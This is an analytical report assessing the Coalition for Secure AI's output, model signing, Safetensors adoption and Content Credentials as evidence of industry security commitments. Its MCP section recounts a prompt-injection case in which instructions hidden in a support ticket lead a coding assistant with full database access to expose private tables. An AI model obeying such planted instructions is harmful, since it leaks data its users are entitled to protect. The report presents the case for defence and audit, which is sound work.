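The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is two years older than NVIDIA's alliance, so enough time has passed to check its promises. Google announced it at the Aspen Security Forum on 18 July 2024. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) lists 13 founding members besides Google: OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, NVIDIA, Intel, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cisco, PayPal, Wiz, Chainguard and GenLab.

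The standards body OASIS Open has hosted CoSAI from the start, so no single company has ever formally controlled it. But Google and Cisco have led it throughout. Google's David LaBianca and Cisco's Omar Santos co-chaired its governing board at launch and still did in July 2026.

### What the founders promised

Adkins and Venables described three workstreams, each of which would write guidance for other people to use. Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* described a much bigger commitment, that every member would follow the same rigorous security standards in its own projects. Adkins and Venables did not promise that. In the charter's statement of purpose, CoSAI (2024) refers to developing and sharing methods. CoSAI could do what Adkins and Venables promised by publishing good documents, but members would have to change their products to meet the commitment Axios described.

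The CFO's *Is the new Coalition for Secure AI just a publicity stunt?* questioned whether competitors could really cooperate, and whether smaller companies would have a say or the founding giants would set the agenda, but it named no critic and offered no evidence. Axios gave a more concrete reason for doubt: many members already had their own standards for securing AI or were writing them. If so, some of CoSAI's later output might have existed without the coalition.

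### What CoSAI had published by October 2026

The table shows the founders' promises alongside the main documents that CoSAI (2026) listed in its second-year review and later announced on its blog.

| Subject | Promised in July 2024 | Published by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software supply chain | Guidance on where AI software comes from and on the risks of other companies' models | Paper on risks and controls (June 2025); paper on signing models and related files (September 2025); maturity model for supply chains (October 2026) |
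| Defenders | A framework for choosing security investments and defences | Incident response framework (October 2025); paper on limiting what AI systems may access (September 2026) |
| Governance | A taxonomy of risks and controls, a checklist and a scorecard | Risk map (September 2025); framework for dividing responsibility between companies (May 2026) |
| AI agents | Nothing; CoSAI added this workstream later | Design principles (July 2025); paper on the Model Context Protocol (January 2026, second version in September); paper on agents' identities (April 2026) |

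CoSAI has published substantial work on every subject it promised to cover and on one other. It started slowly, with the governing board approving the earliest paper in the table, CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), almost eleven months after the launch. Most of the rest followed within sixteen months.

The governance workstream is furthest behind. In July 2026, CoSAI's GitHub page still described its contributors as "working to develop" the taxonomy, checklist and scorecard. The risk map covers at least part of the taxonomy, but no document called a checklist or scorecard appears in the year-two review.

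Counting news items would overstate CoSAI's output, as it would for NVIDIA's alliance. CoSAI dates its signing paper to September 2025 and its incident response framework to October, but OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced both again on 18 November.

### Guidance that nobody can fail

Most of CoSAI's output is guidance that companies can follow in their own way. Such guidance can be useful, but it lets outsiders verify little. One example is CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), which sorts the threats to MCP connections into twelve categories and suggests defences for each. MCP is an open standard, originally from Anthropic, for connecting AI models to tools and data.

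One of its examples concerns Supabase, a database service. Researchers showed that an attacker could write instructions into a customer support ticket. When a coding assistant with full access to the database read the ticket, it could follow those instructions and expose private tables. The paper recommends giving an agent narrow tools, such as one that runs a single prepared query, instead of a tool that can run any query. It also recommends logging each tool the agent chose, the settings it used and the prompt that led to the choice.

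Some of the advice is precise enough to check, such as the rule that organisations "must" verify the code signature of every MCP server before installing it. Other items, such as "regular security reviews", have no interval or pass mark. CoSAI describes the paper as "guidance, not implementation" and promises reference implementations later. It advertises nearly forty threats, but the paper's three tiers contain 34 (7, 8 and 19), and two different threats in the main table are both numbered 8.

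The paper is hard to dismiss as marketing, though. It says MCP has a "fundamental architectural flaw" because the protocol assumes too much trust between the programs it connects. Four of the 30 people credited, including one of the editors, work for Anthropic, which created MCP, so this is the same kind of candour as NVIDIA's warning about NOOA.

In September 2026 CoSAI announced a second version as "a model you can actually audit against", which suggests that the first was not suitable for auditing. A simple test of the new version would be to have two auditors assess the same system and compare their verdicts on each requirement.

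The incident response framework is for people handling an attack in progress. According to OASIS Open, it contains example incidents and playbooks for problems such as poisoned training data and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Outsiders can judge whether the playbooks are sensible but can't tell whether any company has used one during an attack. The SAFE draft from NVIDIA's alliance is less mature, but it would at least set deadlines, and the public could see if a member missed one.

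### A risk map that Google had already drawn

The Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is Google's security scheme from 2023. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* explains where each risk to an AI system is introduced, what exposes it and how to reduce it. For example, weak protection of storage or serving systems introduces the risk of model theft, attacks on those systems expose it, and hardening the systems reduces it. OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) announced that Google had given the underlying data to CoSAI, including what became the CoSAI Risk Map.

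According to Google's *SAIF Risk Assessment*, the company had offered an interactive map and a self-assessment questionnaire for companies since shortly after the three workstreams began. So the closest thing to the promised taxonomy started as work that Google, one of the founders, had already done for itself. The donation still matters because other companies can now change the map and Google cannot quietly withdraw it. Outsiders can measure CoSAI's contribution by comparing the current files with those Google donated.

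### Project CodeGuard: code that outsiders can run

Project CodeGuard is the clearest example of working software from CoSAI. Cisco released it in October 2025 and donated it to CoSAI in February 2026, and NVIDIA's alliance later listed it too. It has security rules that an AI coding assistant reads as it writes code, and tools that convert the rules for different assistants. According to CoSAI, some rules are always active, such as the one against writing passwords into code, and others are "skills" that the assistant looks up when a task requires them. Anyone can install CodeGuard in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and several other assistants, and test whether the code improves.

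Cisco has run such a test. In *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer*, Bartlett gave 2,717 programming tasks to two agents, both built on GPT-5. Only one agent could consult 22 CodeGuard rules. Bartlett then checked the output with static analysis, which uses software to search code for known kinds of flaw without running it.

| Set of tasks | Number of tasks | Flaws found without rules | Flaws found with rules | Reduction |
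|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's own templates | 680 | 107 | 65 | 39% |
| SecurityEval, from the University of Notre Dame | 121 | 66 | 27 | 59% |
| CyberSecEval, from Meta | 1,916 | 242 | 172 | 29% |
| All | 2,717 | 415 | 264 | 36% |

The reduction was statistically significant in all three sets, including the two that Cisco did not write. But most of the code had no detected flaw to begin with. Bartlett's percentages imply that the rules increased the number of answers with no detected flaw by about 80 out of 2,717, or about 3% of all answers. The 36% figure is correct, but a manager who read only that figure would probably expect a bigger change.

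Bartlett acknowledges that the scanners make mistakes, no expert reviewed each answer by hand, the agents were simpler than commercial ones, and other models might respond differently. The test also counted warnings without checking whether the programs still worked. In one example, the task was to decode some data and rebuild the object stored in it. The baseline agent used a Python function that can run an attacker's code. The CodeGuard agent switched to a safer format, which removes the danger but would fail if the incoming data were in the old format.

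Even so, this is a measured result with a stated method, and few of the contributions that NVIDIA's alliance listed included one. The rules and both outside benchmarks are public, so someone unconnected to Cisco could repeat most of the experiment on a newer model.

### How to read a repository

CoSAI keeps both its papers and its code on GitHub, so the same kinds of records exist for each. A commit is a saved change with a date and an author. A pull request is a proposed change that maintainers can merge or reject, and an issue is a public report of a problem. An outsider can learn a good deal from six measures.

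| Measure | Encouraging sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Commits over time | People still make changes months after the launch | Automatic commits look like work, and a finished paper may need none |
| Contributors by employer | Several companies each supply more than one person | Many people use personal email addresses, which hide their employer |
| Outside changes accepted | Maintainers merge substantial pull requests from people at other companies | A corrected typo counts as much as a new feature |
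| Issues answered | A person replies within days and somebody fixes the problem | Software can post replies and close old reports |
| Releases | Numbered versions come with notes on what changed | A new version number costs nothing |
| Dependence on one company | Work would continue if the largest contributor left | The dominant company may simply be the one with the expertise |

The last measure is how many of the past year's commits remain after excluding those from the company whose employees made the most. If almost none remain, the project belongs to that company in practice, even if a neutral host owns the name.

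### Trying this on the AI agents workstream

The repository ws4-secure-design-agentic-systems belongs to the workstream behind the MCP paper. On 26 July 2026, CoSAI's GitHub page listed it with 120 stars, which users give to bookmark or praise a repository, and 40 forks, which are copies users make under their own accounts. Both figures were the highest among the six repositories featured on the page, but they are small for a group whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

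Forks are a little more informative than stars here, because outsiders usually fork a repository before proposing a change. The defenders' repository had 36 forks and 63 stars, while the governance workstream's had only 5 forks and 34 stars. The low fork count is consistent with the workstream's unfinished checklist and scorecard, although the risk map has a separate repository with 35 forks and 92 stars.

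GitHub labels the agents repository "Jupyter Notebook", a format that mixes code with text. The label suggests that the repository contains some code, but not how much. GitHub ignores ordinary documents when it picks a label, so a few notebooks in a repository full of papers could be enough to produce this one.

The organisation's front page does not show commits, issues or pull requests, so a reader has to open the repository to see them. The MCP paper lists the people who worked on it, nearly all with their employers. Counting leads, editors, contributors and committee chairs, it names 30 people from 15 companies. Seven are from IBM, one is from its subsidiary Red Hat, four are from Anthropic and three are from Dell. Without IBM and Red Hat, 22 people would remain, so the paper does not depend on one company.

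The list also partly answers The CFO's question about smaller companies. Alex Polyakov of the security firm Adversa AI is one of the workstream's leads, and two of the people listed give no employer. Any developer can take part in CoSAI for free, but the governing board decides what CoSAI approves, and taking part in a workstream does not bring a seat on the board.

The same list shows how loosely a press release can assign credit. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) presented the paper as drawing on contributions from sponsors and partners, and named ten premier sponsors. Five of them, EY, Meta, Microsoft, Snyk and Zscaler, have nobody on the list. Meta's case is particularly odd because CoSAI (2026) did not announce that Meta had joined until a week after that press release. These companies may have contributed money,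 and a Microsoft employee co-led the supply chain workstream, but their names in the press release are not evidence that they worked on this paper.

Of the 14 founders, 11 had someone credited on the MCP paper or among the workstream leads whom OASIS Open quoted in November 2025. The other three were Chainguard, GenLab and OpenAI. They may be credited on other papers, so the next step would be to check those before concluding that they lent only their names.

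An outsider needs the commit history to tell someone who wrote a chapter from someone who attended two meetings, because a list of names doesn't show the difference. The MCP paper makes that history easier to use. Its cover has a 40-character version code in the format that Git, the software behind GitHub, uses to identify an exact version of a repository. With that code, a reader should be able to find the text the board approved in January and see who has changed it since.

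### Bought stars, abandoned code and automatic commits

Stars are the easiest number on a GitHub page to buy. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched public records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. It looked for accounts that had starred one repository and done almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository got stars from 25 or more of the accounts within 30 days.

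This produced 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Fake accounts sometimes star popular projects to look normal, so He and colleagues kept only repositories where suspicious stars made up a large share of the total, which left 18,617 with probable fake-star campaigns. The researchers can't prove that any single star was fake, but the pattern is convincing because 90% of those repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample.

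Many of the deleted repositories were probably malware posing as pirated software or game cheats. Among the repositories still online, AI projects made up about 17%, the largest group after spam and phishing. The problem also grew quickly. In July 2024, the month CoSAI launched, about one in six repositories that gained 50 or more stars had a suspected campaign.

Buying stars did little for a project's real popularity. A 1% increase in fake stars was followed by about 0.07% more genuine stars the next month, compared with 0.36% for a 1% increase in genuine stars. After two months the association turned negative. He and colleagues warn that this does not prove causation, since a careless maintainer might both buy stars and neglect the project.

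Sellers usually offer stars in batches of 50 or 100, so one order could nearly double the count on CoSAI's most popular featured repository. CoSAI's modest totals give no reason to suspect that anybody bought stars for it, but a difference of 50 stars between two security projects means very little. He and colleagues also found that the suspect accounts seldom opened issues, commented or proposed changes. These activities are much harder to fake, so the records of them deserve more time.

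Abandoned code is a more likely problem for an industry initiative than bought stars. A company can publish a tool in time for a conference, collect the press coverage and never update it again. It can also donate a project because it no longer wants to pay for the upkeep. Cisco wrote that it would keep dedicated engineers on CodeGuard, and that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft "will continue to contribute". Anyone can check both statements by looking in the repository at whose changes the maintainers have merged since February 2026, and where those contributors work. If they all work for Cisco, then Cisco is still doing the development under the new owner.

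The date of the last update is harder to interpret for a document than for software. A security tool that nobody has updated for a year is probably unsafe to rely on, but a paper of the same age may just be finished. The MCP paper had a second version after eight months, which is good evidence that people kept working.

Automatic commits cause the opposite error by making an idle project look busy. Many projects use software that updates their dependencies or reformats files, and each run can add a commit. CodeGuard's conversion tools could also inflate the figures, since a single edit to a rule may produce a new file for every supported assistant. An outsider should exclude accounts marked as bots, then read a sample of the remaining changes. People can also fake activity deliberately. A study by He and colleagues found that about 15% of the accounts in suspected campaigns looked more realistic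 because they also created repositories and uploaded code, and some may have done so only to avoid detection.

### Who uses the output?

CoSAI's year-two review lists papers, working groups and new partners, but names no product or company that uses any of them. Cisco wrote that it had applied CodeGuard, its own software, internally "with great success", but gave no figures. It also mentioned interest from organisations across industries without naming any.

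A useful comparison comes from He and colleagues, who reported that a security company, Socket, had built their detector into its product and that it had raised alerts for 283 of two million customer software inventories. The number is small, but readers learn which product uses the detector and how often the feature mattered. An outsider would learn more from one such sentence about CodeGuard or the risk map than from another list of sponsors.

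Interest from other organisations can look more independent than it is. *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (Molloy and Wampler, 2025) summarises CoSAI's MCP work in a guide for the AI Alliance, another industry group. But Ian Molloy of IBM is also one of the leads of the workstream that wrote CoSAI's paper. The guide may have brought the advice to new readers, but it isn't evidence that an outside group assessed the paper and chose to adopt it.

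The MCP standard is a better place to look for the paper's influence. The paper recommends changes to the protocol, and CoSAI wrote that it was working with Anthropic and MCP's maintainers. If a later revision includes one of those changes and its discussion thread cites the paper, the paper has influenced software that many companies use. Without that citation, the maintainers may have had the idea themselves.

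CoSAI's supporters can fairly reply that guidance is meant to change what happens inside companies, which public repositories can't show. Suppose a bank's security team reads the MCP paper, makes a list of approved servers and blocks the rest. The bank is now safer, but GitHub shows almost no sign of the change. The bank also has good reason not to publish its list, which would tell attackers what software it runs. On this view, CoSAI's code is a poor measure of whether companies use its guidance.

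A quiet repository does not mean nobody uses the advice, but the same argument could be made for a useless paper, so it needs evidence from outside the repository. CoSAI, which had more than 40 industry partners by November 2025, could ask them which recommendations they have adopted and publish the totals without naming anyone. A company could mention the framework in a report on an incident it has already disclosed, and customers could put the MCP controls into their contracts. None of this would reveal a list of servers or a network diagram.

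### MOSAIC: coordinating the guidance

Companies also have to choose whose guidance to follow. CoSAI wrote in its 2024 charter that developers faced a patchwork of inconsistent guidelines. Nearly two years later, eight organisations and projects launched Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination, or MOSAIC, because the frameworks still often conflicted, according to Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026). CoSAI is a founding member, along with the US standards agency NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and others.

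Many groups besides CoSAI contribute to the patchwork of AI security advice. But security teams now have to reconcile CoSAI's papers with the rest, so publishing more of them cannot by itself fix the problem CoSAI set out to solve. These efforts also share members. The Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, have joined CoSAI's technical steering committee, and both are represented in MOSAIC. This overlap should make coordination easier, but it also means that three press releases about cooperation may involve many of the same people.

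MOSAIC plans to start by producing shared definitions and a way to align existing guidance. Its members would show progress if they merged two overlapping frameworks or withdrew one, because they would have to give up guidance published under their own names. If MOSAIC only publishes another framework, security teams will have one more document to reconcile.

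## Model signing and safe file formats: following a specification into deployed products

CoSAI's paper on model signing is easier to trace into products than most of CoSAI's other guidance, because a signature is a file that anybody can look for and test. Signing addresses the risk that somebody alters a model between its publisher and its user. Safer file formats address the risk that opening a model file runs code an attacker has hidden in it. Both risks affect anyone who downloads models from strangers. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted about 2.67 million public model repositories on 28 February 2026.

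### How opening a file can run code

Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in tool for storing objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that those instructions can import and call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the user's computer. Researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal login details or give an attacker remote control of the machine as soon as the user loads them.

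Hugging Face released Safetensors in September 2022 to remove this risk. A Safetensors file starts with the length of its header. The header lists the name, data type and position of each block of numbers, and the rest of the file contains the numbers. The loading software copies them into memory without running any code from the file.

The Safetensors format is safe because it can store so little. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) notes that it leaves out the model's architecture, which the user's software has to supply. The format doesn't make it any safer to run ordinary Python files from the same repository.

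### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation project, publishes a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process with five steps:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and the configuration. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing one byte of the file produces a different code.
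2. The software lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher holds.
4. The publisher releases the signature as a separate file beside the model.
5. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If any of them differ, verification fails.

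Because the signature is separate, it works with any model format. Publishers who don't want to manage a private key can use Sigstore, an open-source signing service. *Sigstore's Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the service issues a short-lived certificate tied to the publisher's login and records the signing in a public log, where a company can spot a rogue employee signing in its name. Content Credentials apply a similar idea to images and video.

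A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or account signed exactly these files. It does not show that the model is safe, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) acknowledges that signing cannot guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. If a publisher signed a pickle file containing malware, the signature would still be valid.

The signature also detects only changes made after signing. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them to NGC, its model catalogue, so an insider could have altered one between training and signing without invalidating the signature. One of the signed models NVIDIA displays is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that the copy came from NVIDIA, but not that it matches what Meta released.

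CoSAI's paper goes too far when it says signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If a signed model turned out to be harmful, the signature would help prove who had released it.

### From Google's plan to version 1.1.1

In October 2023, Google (2023) said it wanted AI frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build and run models, to sign each model when saving it and verify it when loading it. It also wanted model catalogues to put a badge on signed models. In April 2025, Google (2025) launched the first stable version of the signing library with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, as part of OpenSSF. The OMS specification followed in June, and CoSAI's governing board approved its paper in September.

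*NVIDIA's Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* dates the company's first signatures to March 2025, a month before the stable library and three months before OpenSSF formalised OMS. Sigstore's release notes are consistent with that account. Version 1.0.1 restored support for experimental signatures that had "gone to production systems", and the maintainers copied the old version's bugs so that those signatures would still verify. The notes do not name NVIDIA, but the maintainers' effort suggests that the signatures were in use.

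The same release fixed a serious fault in the command-line tool, which could report success to both users and other programs after a signature had failed verification. A company that had automated its checks with version 1.0 could have accepted altered models without knowing. The project deserves credit for publishing the fault, but the fault also shows that users who run a verifier may not be getting the protection they expect.

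*Sigstore's model-signing 1.1.1 (2025)* came out on 10 October 2025 and was still the latest version in May 2026. It labels the package "alpha", which normally means an early version, although the project had called 1.0 stable. The label may just be out of date.

CoSAI's paper compares OMS with several other signing formats and recommends OMS. It also describes three levels of maturity. At the first level, a company signs its own models. At the second, signatures link a model to the models and data it came from. At the third, signed records describe how the company built the model, so that software can check them against a policy.

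The CoSAI paper's recommendation is not independent, because three people who worked on the paper were recommending their own work. Google's Mihai Maruseac, an editor of the paper, chairs OpenSSF's model signing project. Two of his three co-authors on the OMS announcement, from HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, also contributed to the paper. All three know the subject better than most people.

The dates also limit how much credit CoSAI can take. Google announced its plan nine months before CoSAI launched, and NVIDIA had been signing models for six months when the paper appeared. CoSAI may have influenced companies that started later.

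### Which catalogues sign, and who checks

NVIDIA has the best record. It says it has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025, and outsiders can test this with a command that lists the catalogue's models and shows whether each has a signed version. But to verify a model, users have to install the verifier, fetch the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run the check themselves.

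IBM released its signed Granite 4.0 models in October 2025. *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that IBM called them the first in the world to be both cryptographically signed and certified to ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. NVIDIA had already been signing models for about seven months, so the claim to be first depends on the certification as well. *IBM's Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing "an experimental feature" and gives one procedure for models up to version 4.2 and another from version 5.0. The newer procedure also requires users to compare the certificate fingerprints on their screen with those on IBM's page.

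Google's Kaggle is harder to classify. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Google and its partners "integrated" OMS into Kaggle, which might suggest that every Kaggle model is already signed, but it then describes a prototype and an experiment. In the prototype, Kaggle would sign each model during upload with the uploader's identity, verify the signature itself and display the result. That would be convenient for publishers, but users would be trusting Kaggle's check unless they ran their own.

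Hugging Face instead lets developers sign commits to prove who made them, according to its *Hub documentation*. In a discussion on the company's forum, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user complained that checks on his own computer sometimes disagreed with the website's badge because there was no common place to find other users' public keys. Publishers can still add an OMS signature to a repository if they choose.

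None of these companies describes a mainstream framework that verifies OMS signatures by default when it loads a model. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues wrote only that further library integrations were planned. NVIDIA now has the badge for signed models that Google set as a goal in 2023, but there is no launch date to report for the automatic framework checks Google also wanted.

### How widely developers use Safetensors

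Safetensors has got much further into deployed products. *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that Hugging Face's Transformers and vLLM, two major programs for running models, support it natively. *Hugging Face's Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls it the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face's site. But by April 2026, PyTorch, the framework behind many pickle models, had not adopted it for its own save function. Hugging Face wrote only that it was working with the PyTorch team towards that.

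Researchers have reported very different figures for its use, mostly because they counted different things. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counted individual files, while *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) gives a figure for models in general. Kellas and colleagues, and later *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), looked only at repositories with roughly 1,000 or more downloads a month.

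| Published or measured | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Published October 2024 | 22,834 model files in 4,023 repositories | 59% in formats the researchers class as unsafe |
| Measured March 2025 | 16,661 popular repositories of any age | 44.9% contain pickle; 21% contain only pickle |
| Published January 2026 | Models in general | 6.6% use Safetensors |
| Published October 2026 | 10,023 popular repositories created from July 2025 to June 2026 | 9.3% contain pickle |

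The 44.9% and 9.3% figures for pickle in popular repositories are not directly comparable, because the newer one leaves out every repository created before July 2025, and many of those still hold their old files. The 9.3% figure does suggest that most publishers of popular new models now avoid pickle. The 59% figure is high partly because it counts formats such as ONNX as unsafe, although Kellas and colleagues know of no real attacks that used ONNX.

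Much of the early adoption was automatic. Hugging Face built a tool that converts PyTorch models to Safetensors and sends the owners the new files as pull requests. Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 repositories that predated Safetensors and were updated in 2024. Of the 418 commits that added a Safetensors file, 95.7% accepted the tool's conversion. Across the site, owners had left 83.5% of the tool's pull requests open and merged 13.9%, though the share merged rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

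Of the repositories that had converted to Safetensors, 98.7% kept their old, unsafe PyTorch files. Repositories containing pickle files had over 2.1 billion monthly downloads in March 2025, but about 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that also offered Safetensors. These totals don't show which file each user loaded, so they can't show how many people were exposed.

A file in an unsafe format isn't necessarily malicious. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) tested 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face and flagged 23 as suspicious, or about one in 3,400. Pickle is dangerous because users can't easily tell which files are malicious. Hugging Face scans for malicious files, but Qin and colleagues found that the scanner it uses wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Users who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the scanner's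 warnings, including correct ones.

The two measures are also independent. IBM signs its Granite language models, yet Qin and colleagues found that a pickle model from IBM's Granite account was downloaded 2.6 million times a month.

### Available, supported, default, enforced

A company can say it "has adopted" a security measure at four different stages. The measure is available once anyone can obtain it, supported if users can turn it on in a product, on by default if the product applies it unless users turn it off, and enforced if users cannot proceed without it.

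| Stage | Model signing | Safetensors |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Stable library since April 2025, specification since June 2025 | Since September 2022 |
| Supported | NVIDIA and IBM publish signatures that users can check by hand | Transformers, vLLM and others load the format |
| Default | NVIDIA signs all its own NGC models, but users' software does not verify them automatically | The usual format for models on Hugging Face |
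| Enforced | Only where a company sets its own rule, such as refusing unsigned models | Not on Hugging Face, which still hosts new pickle models |

Signing and verifying need separate entries because different people do them. NVIDIA can make signing the default by changing its own publishing process, but its customers are protected only if their software checks the signatures.

PyTorch shows why a default is weaker than enforcement. In 2022 it introduced a restricted loader that lets a pickle file call only a short list of approved functions, and in version 2.6 it made this loader the default. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that held only pickle models and found that 15.4% contained a model the loader would reject. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this in its loading function, so a user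 can lose the protection without choosing to.

Enforcement would also stop attackers from getting around signing. An attacker who alters a signed model can delete its signature, and software that accepts unsigned models will still load it. CoSAI's paper recommends that companies set a deployment policy, which could reject models that lack a trusted signature or use the pickle format.

### When 80% of models are signed and 5% of downloads are verified

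Suppose publishers have signed 800 of the 1,000 models in a catalogue, and users verify the signatures on 5,000 of their 100,000 monthly downloads. The catalogue's operator can truthfully advertise that 80% of its models are signed, even though users don't verify 95% of downloads.

Signed models account for 80,000 of the downloads, and users verify 5,000 of those, or one in 16. If publishers signed the remaining 200 models and users kept checking at the same rate, verified downloads would rise to 6,250. If users' software checked every signed model by default, verified downloads would rise to 80,000 even if publishers signed no more models. The catalogue's headline figure would still be 80%, so it would not reflect this more important improvement.

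A low rate of checking is more useful against attacks on every user than against attacks on one. If an attacker replaces a signed model in the catalogue, everyone who downloads it gets the altered copy, and on average 15 people will download it before somebody runs a check. That person can warn the others, provided they don't dismiss the failed check as a bad download. An attacker who alters only the copy sent to one chosen victim has a 94% chance of escaping the check.

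### Altering one byte

An outsider can test signing in an afternoon with one of NVIDIA's smaller models:

1. Install the current version of the verifier, then download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate.
2. Run the verifier. It should print "Verification succeeded."
3. Copy the model, change one byte in the middle of the weights file with a hex editor, and run the verifier on the copy. It should fail, and its exit code, which tells other programs whether a command worked, should also report failure. Version 1.0 could get this wrong.
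4. Open the altered copy in the software that would normally run it, without using the verifier.

If the second and third steps go as expected, the signature and the tool work. The fourth step tests what an ordinary user would see. Changing one byte in the weights usually alters a single number, so the model will probably load and seem normal. If it loads without a warning, the software is not checking signatures by default.

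Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download the certificate from the same service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and the check would still pass. A careful user would keep a certificate from an earlier download and compare it with the new one.

### Does adopting a cheap measure show anything?

A sceptic could argue that companies adopt these measures because they are cheap and good for business, so adoption doesn't show whether a company would keep a more expensive promise. The promoters' material supports much of this argument. In its paper, CoSAI tells producers that signing can win them a larger market share and help them assert ownership of their models. The leads of the workstream that wrote the paper promised "tangible business value" in OASIS Open's announcement. In the same paper, NVIDIA describes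 adding signatures to its publishing process as "seamless".

Safetensors also has commercial appeal because it loads quickly. Casey and colleagues quote a developer who wrote that the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" as in the faster loading. *Linux Foundation's PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project (2026)* advertises both speed and security.

The sceptic is right that adopting Safetensors doesn't show a company is committed to safety, since by Spence's reasoning an easy step cannot separate committed companies from the rest. But the format makes users safer whatever the publisher's motive, and a measure that also saves companies time is more likely to last than one that depends on their goodwill.

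Skipping an easy step can reveal more about a company than taking it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the companies that publish model weights are committed to security, and that 95% of the committed companies and 60% of the others sign their models. A signature then raises the estimated chance that a company is committed from 50% to only 61%, but a missing signature lowers it to 11%. Real signing rates are probably far lower while the tools are new, which would make a missing signature much weaker evidence. The test does not apply to companies that release no weights, because the public has nothing to verify.

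A company can take both measures further by deleting old pickle files and refusing to load unsigned models. The first can break customers' software, and the second would annoy users who want to try something new. Taking either step despite the complaints is better evidence of commitment to security than a "Signed" badge.

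## Content Credentials: a published standard, open code and wide adoption, tested on real platforms

Content Credentials are signed records of how somebody made or edited a picture, video or sound recording. The signature is much like the one on a signed AI model, but Content Credentials have had longer to spread and have better-known backers. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard, and its members include several of the largest AI developers and social media companies. C2PA can offer nearly every kind of evidence an outsider might ask for, from versioned specifications to cameras on sale.

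Outsiders have posted AI-made files on those companies' platforms and counted how many were labeled. In the first large test, two thirds of the posts were not labeled correctly.

### How a credential works

When someone makes a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, OpenAI's software writes statements about the video, such as the tool's name and that generative AI made it. The software signs these statements together with a hash of the file, much as a publisher signs an AI model, but stores the signed package, called a manifest, inside the video file. An outside service can add a trusted timestamp.

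Later, a program called a validator checks the signature and looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted issuers. A camera can sign a photo the same way when taking it, and editing software can add its changes to the record.

A valid credential doesn't prove that a picture is truthful. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, explain that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts whoever signed it. The system is also voluntary, and C2PA (2025) describes its aim as "global, opt-in" adoption. In its security notes, C2PA acknowledges that the design doesn't protect against somebody removing the whole manifest. Taking a screenshot removes it, so a picture without a credential may be genuine or fake.

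### What C2PA can show

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021, according to C2PA's news archive. The coalition released version 1.0 of its specification in January 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Adobe also leads a sister group, the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), which promotes the standard. The CAI's *4,000 members* describes the free tools the group keeps on GitHub, its *5,000 members* reports on a Sony camcorder, and its *Raising the bar for trust* introduces a programme for certifying products.

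| Kind of evidence | What exists |
|---|---|
| Neutral host | The Joint Development Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation |
| Specification | Draft in September 2021, version 1.0 in January 2022, versions 2.3 and 2.4 in January and April 2026 |
| Code | Free open-source tools for adding and reading credentials |
| Conformance programme | Two security levels; Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher one |
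| Shared infrastructure | A public register of certified products and certificate issuers |
| Products | Cameras from Sony and Nikon, the Pixel 10, and image generators from OpenAI and Google |
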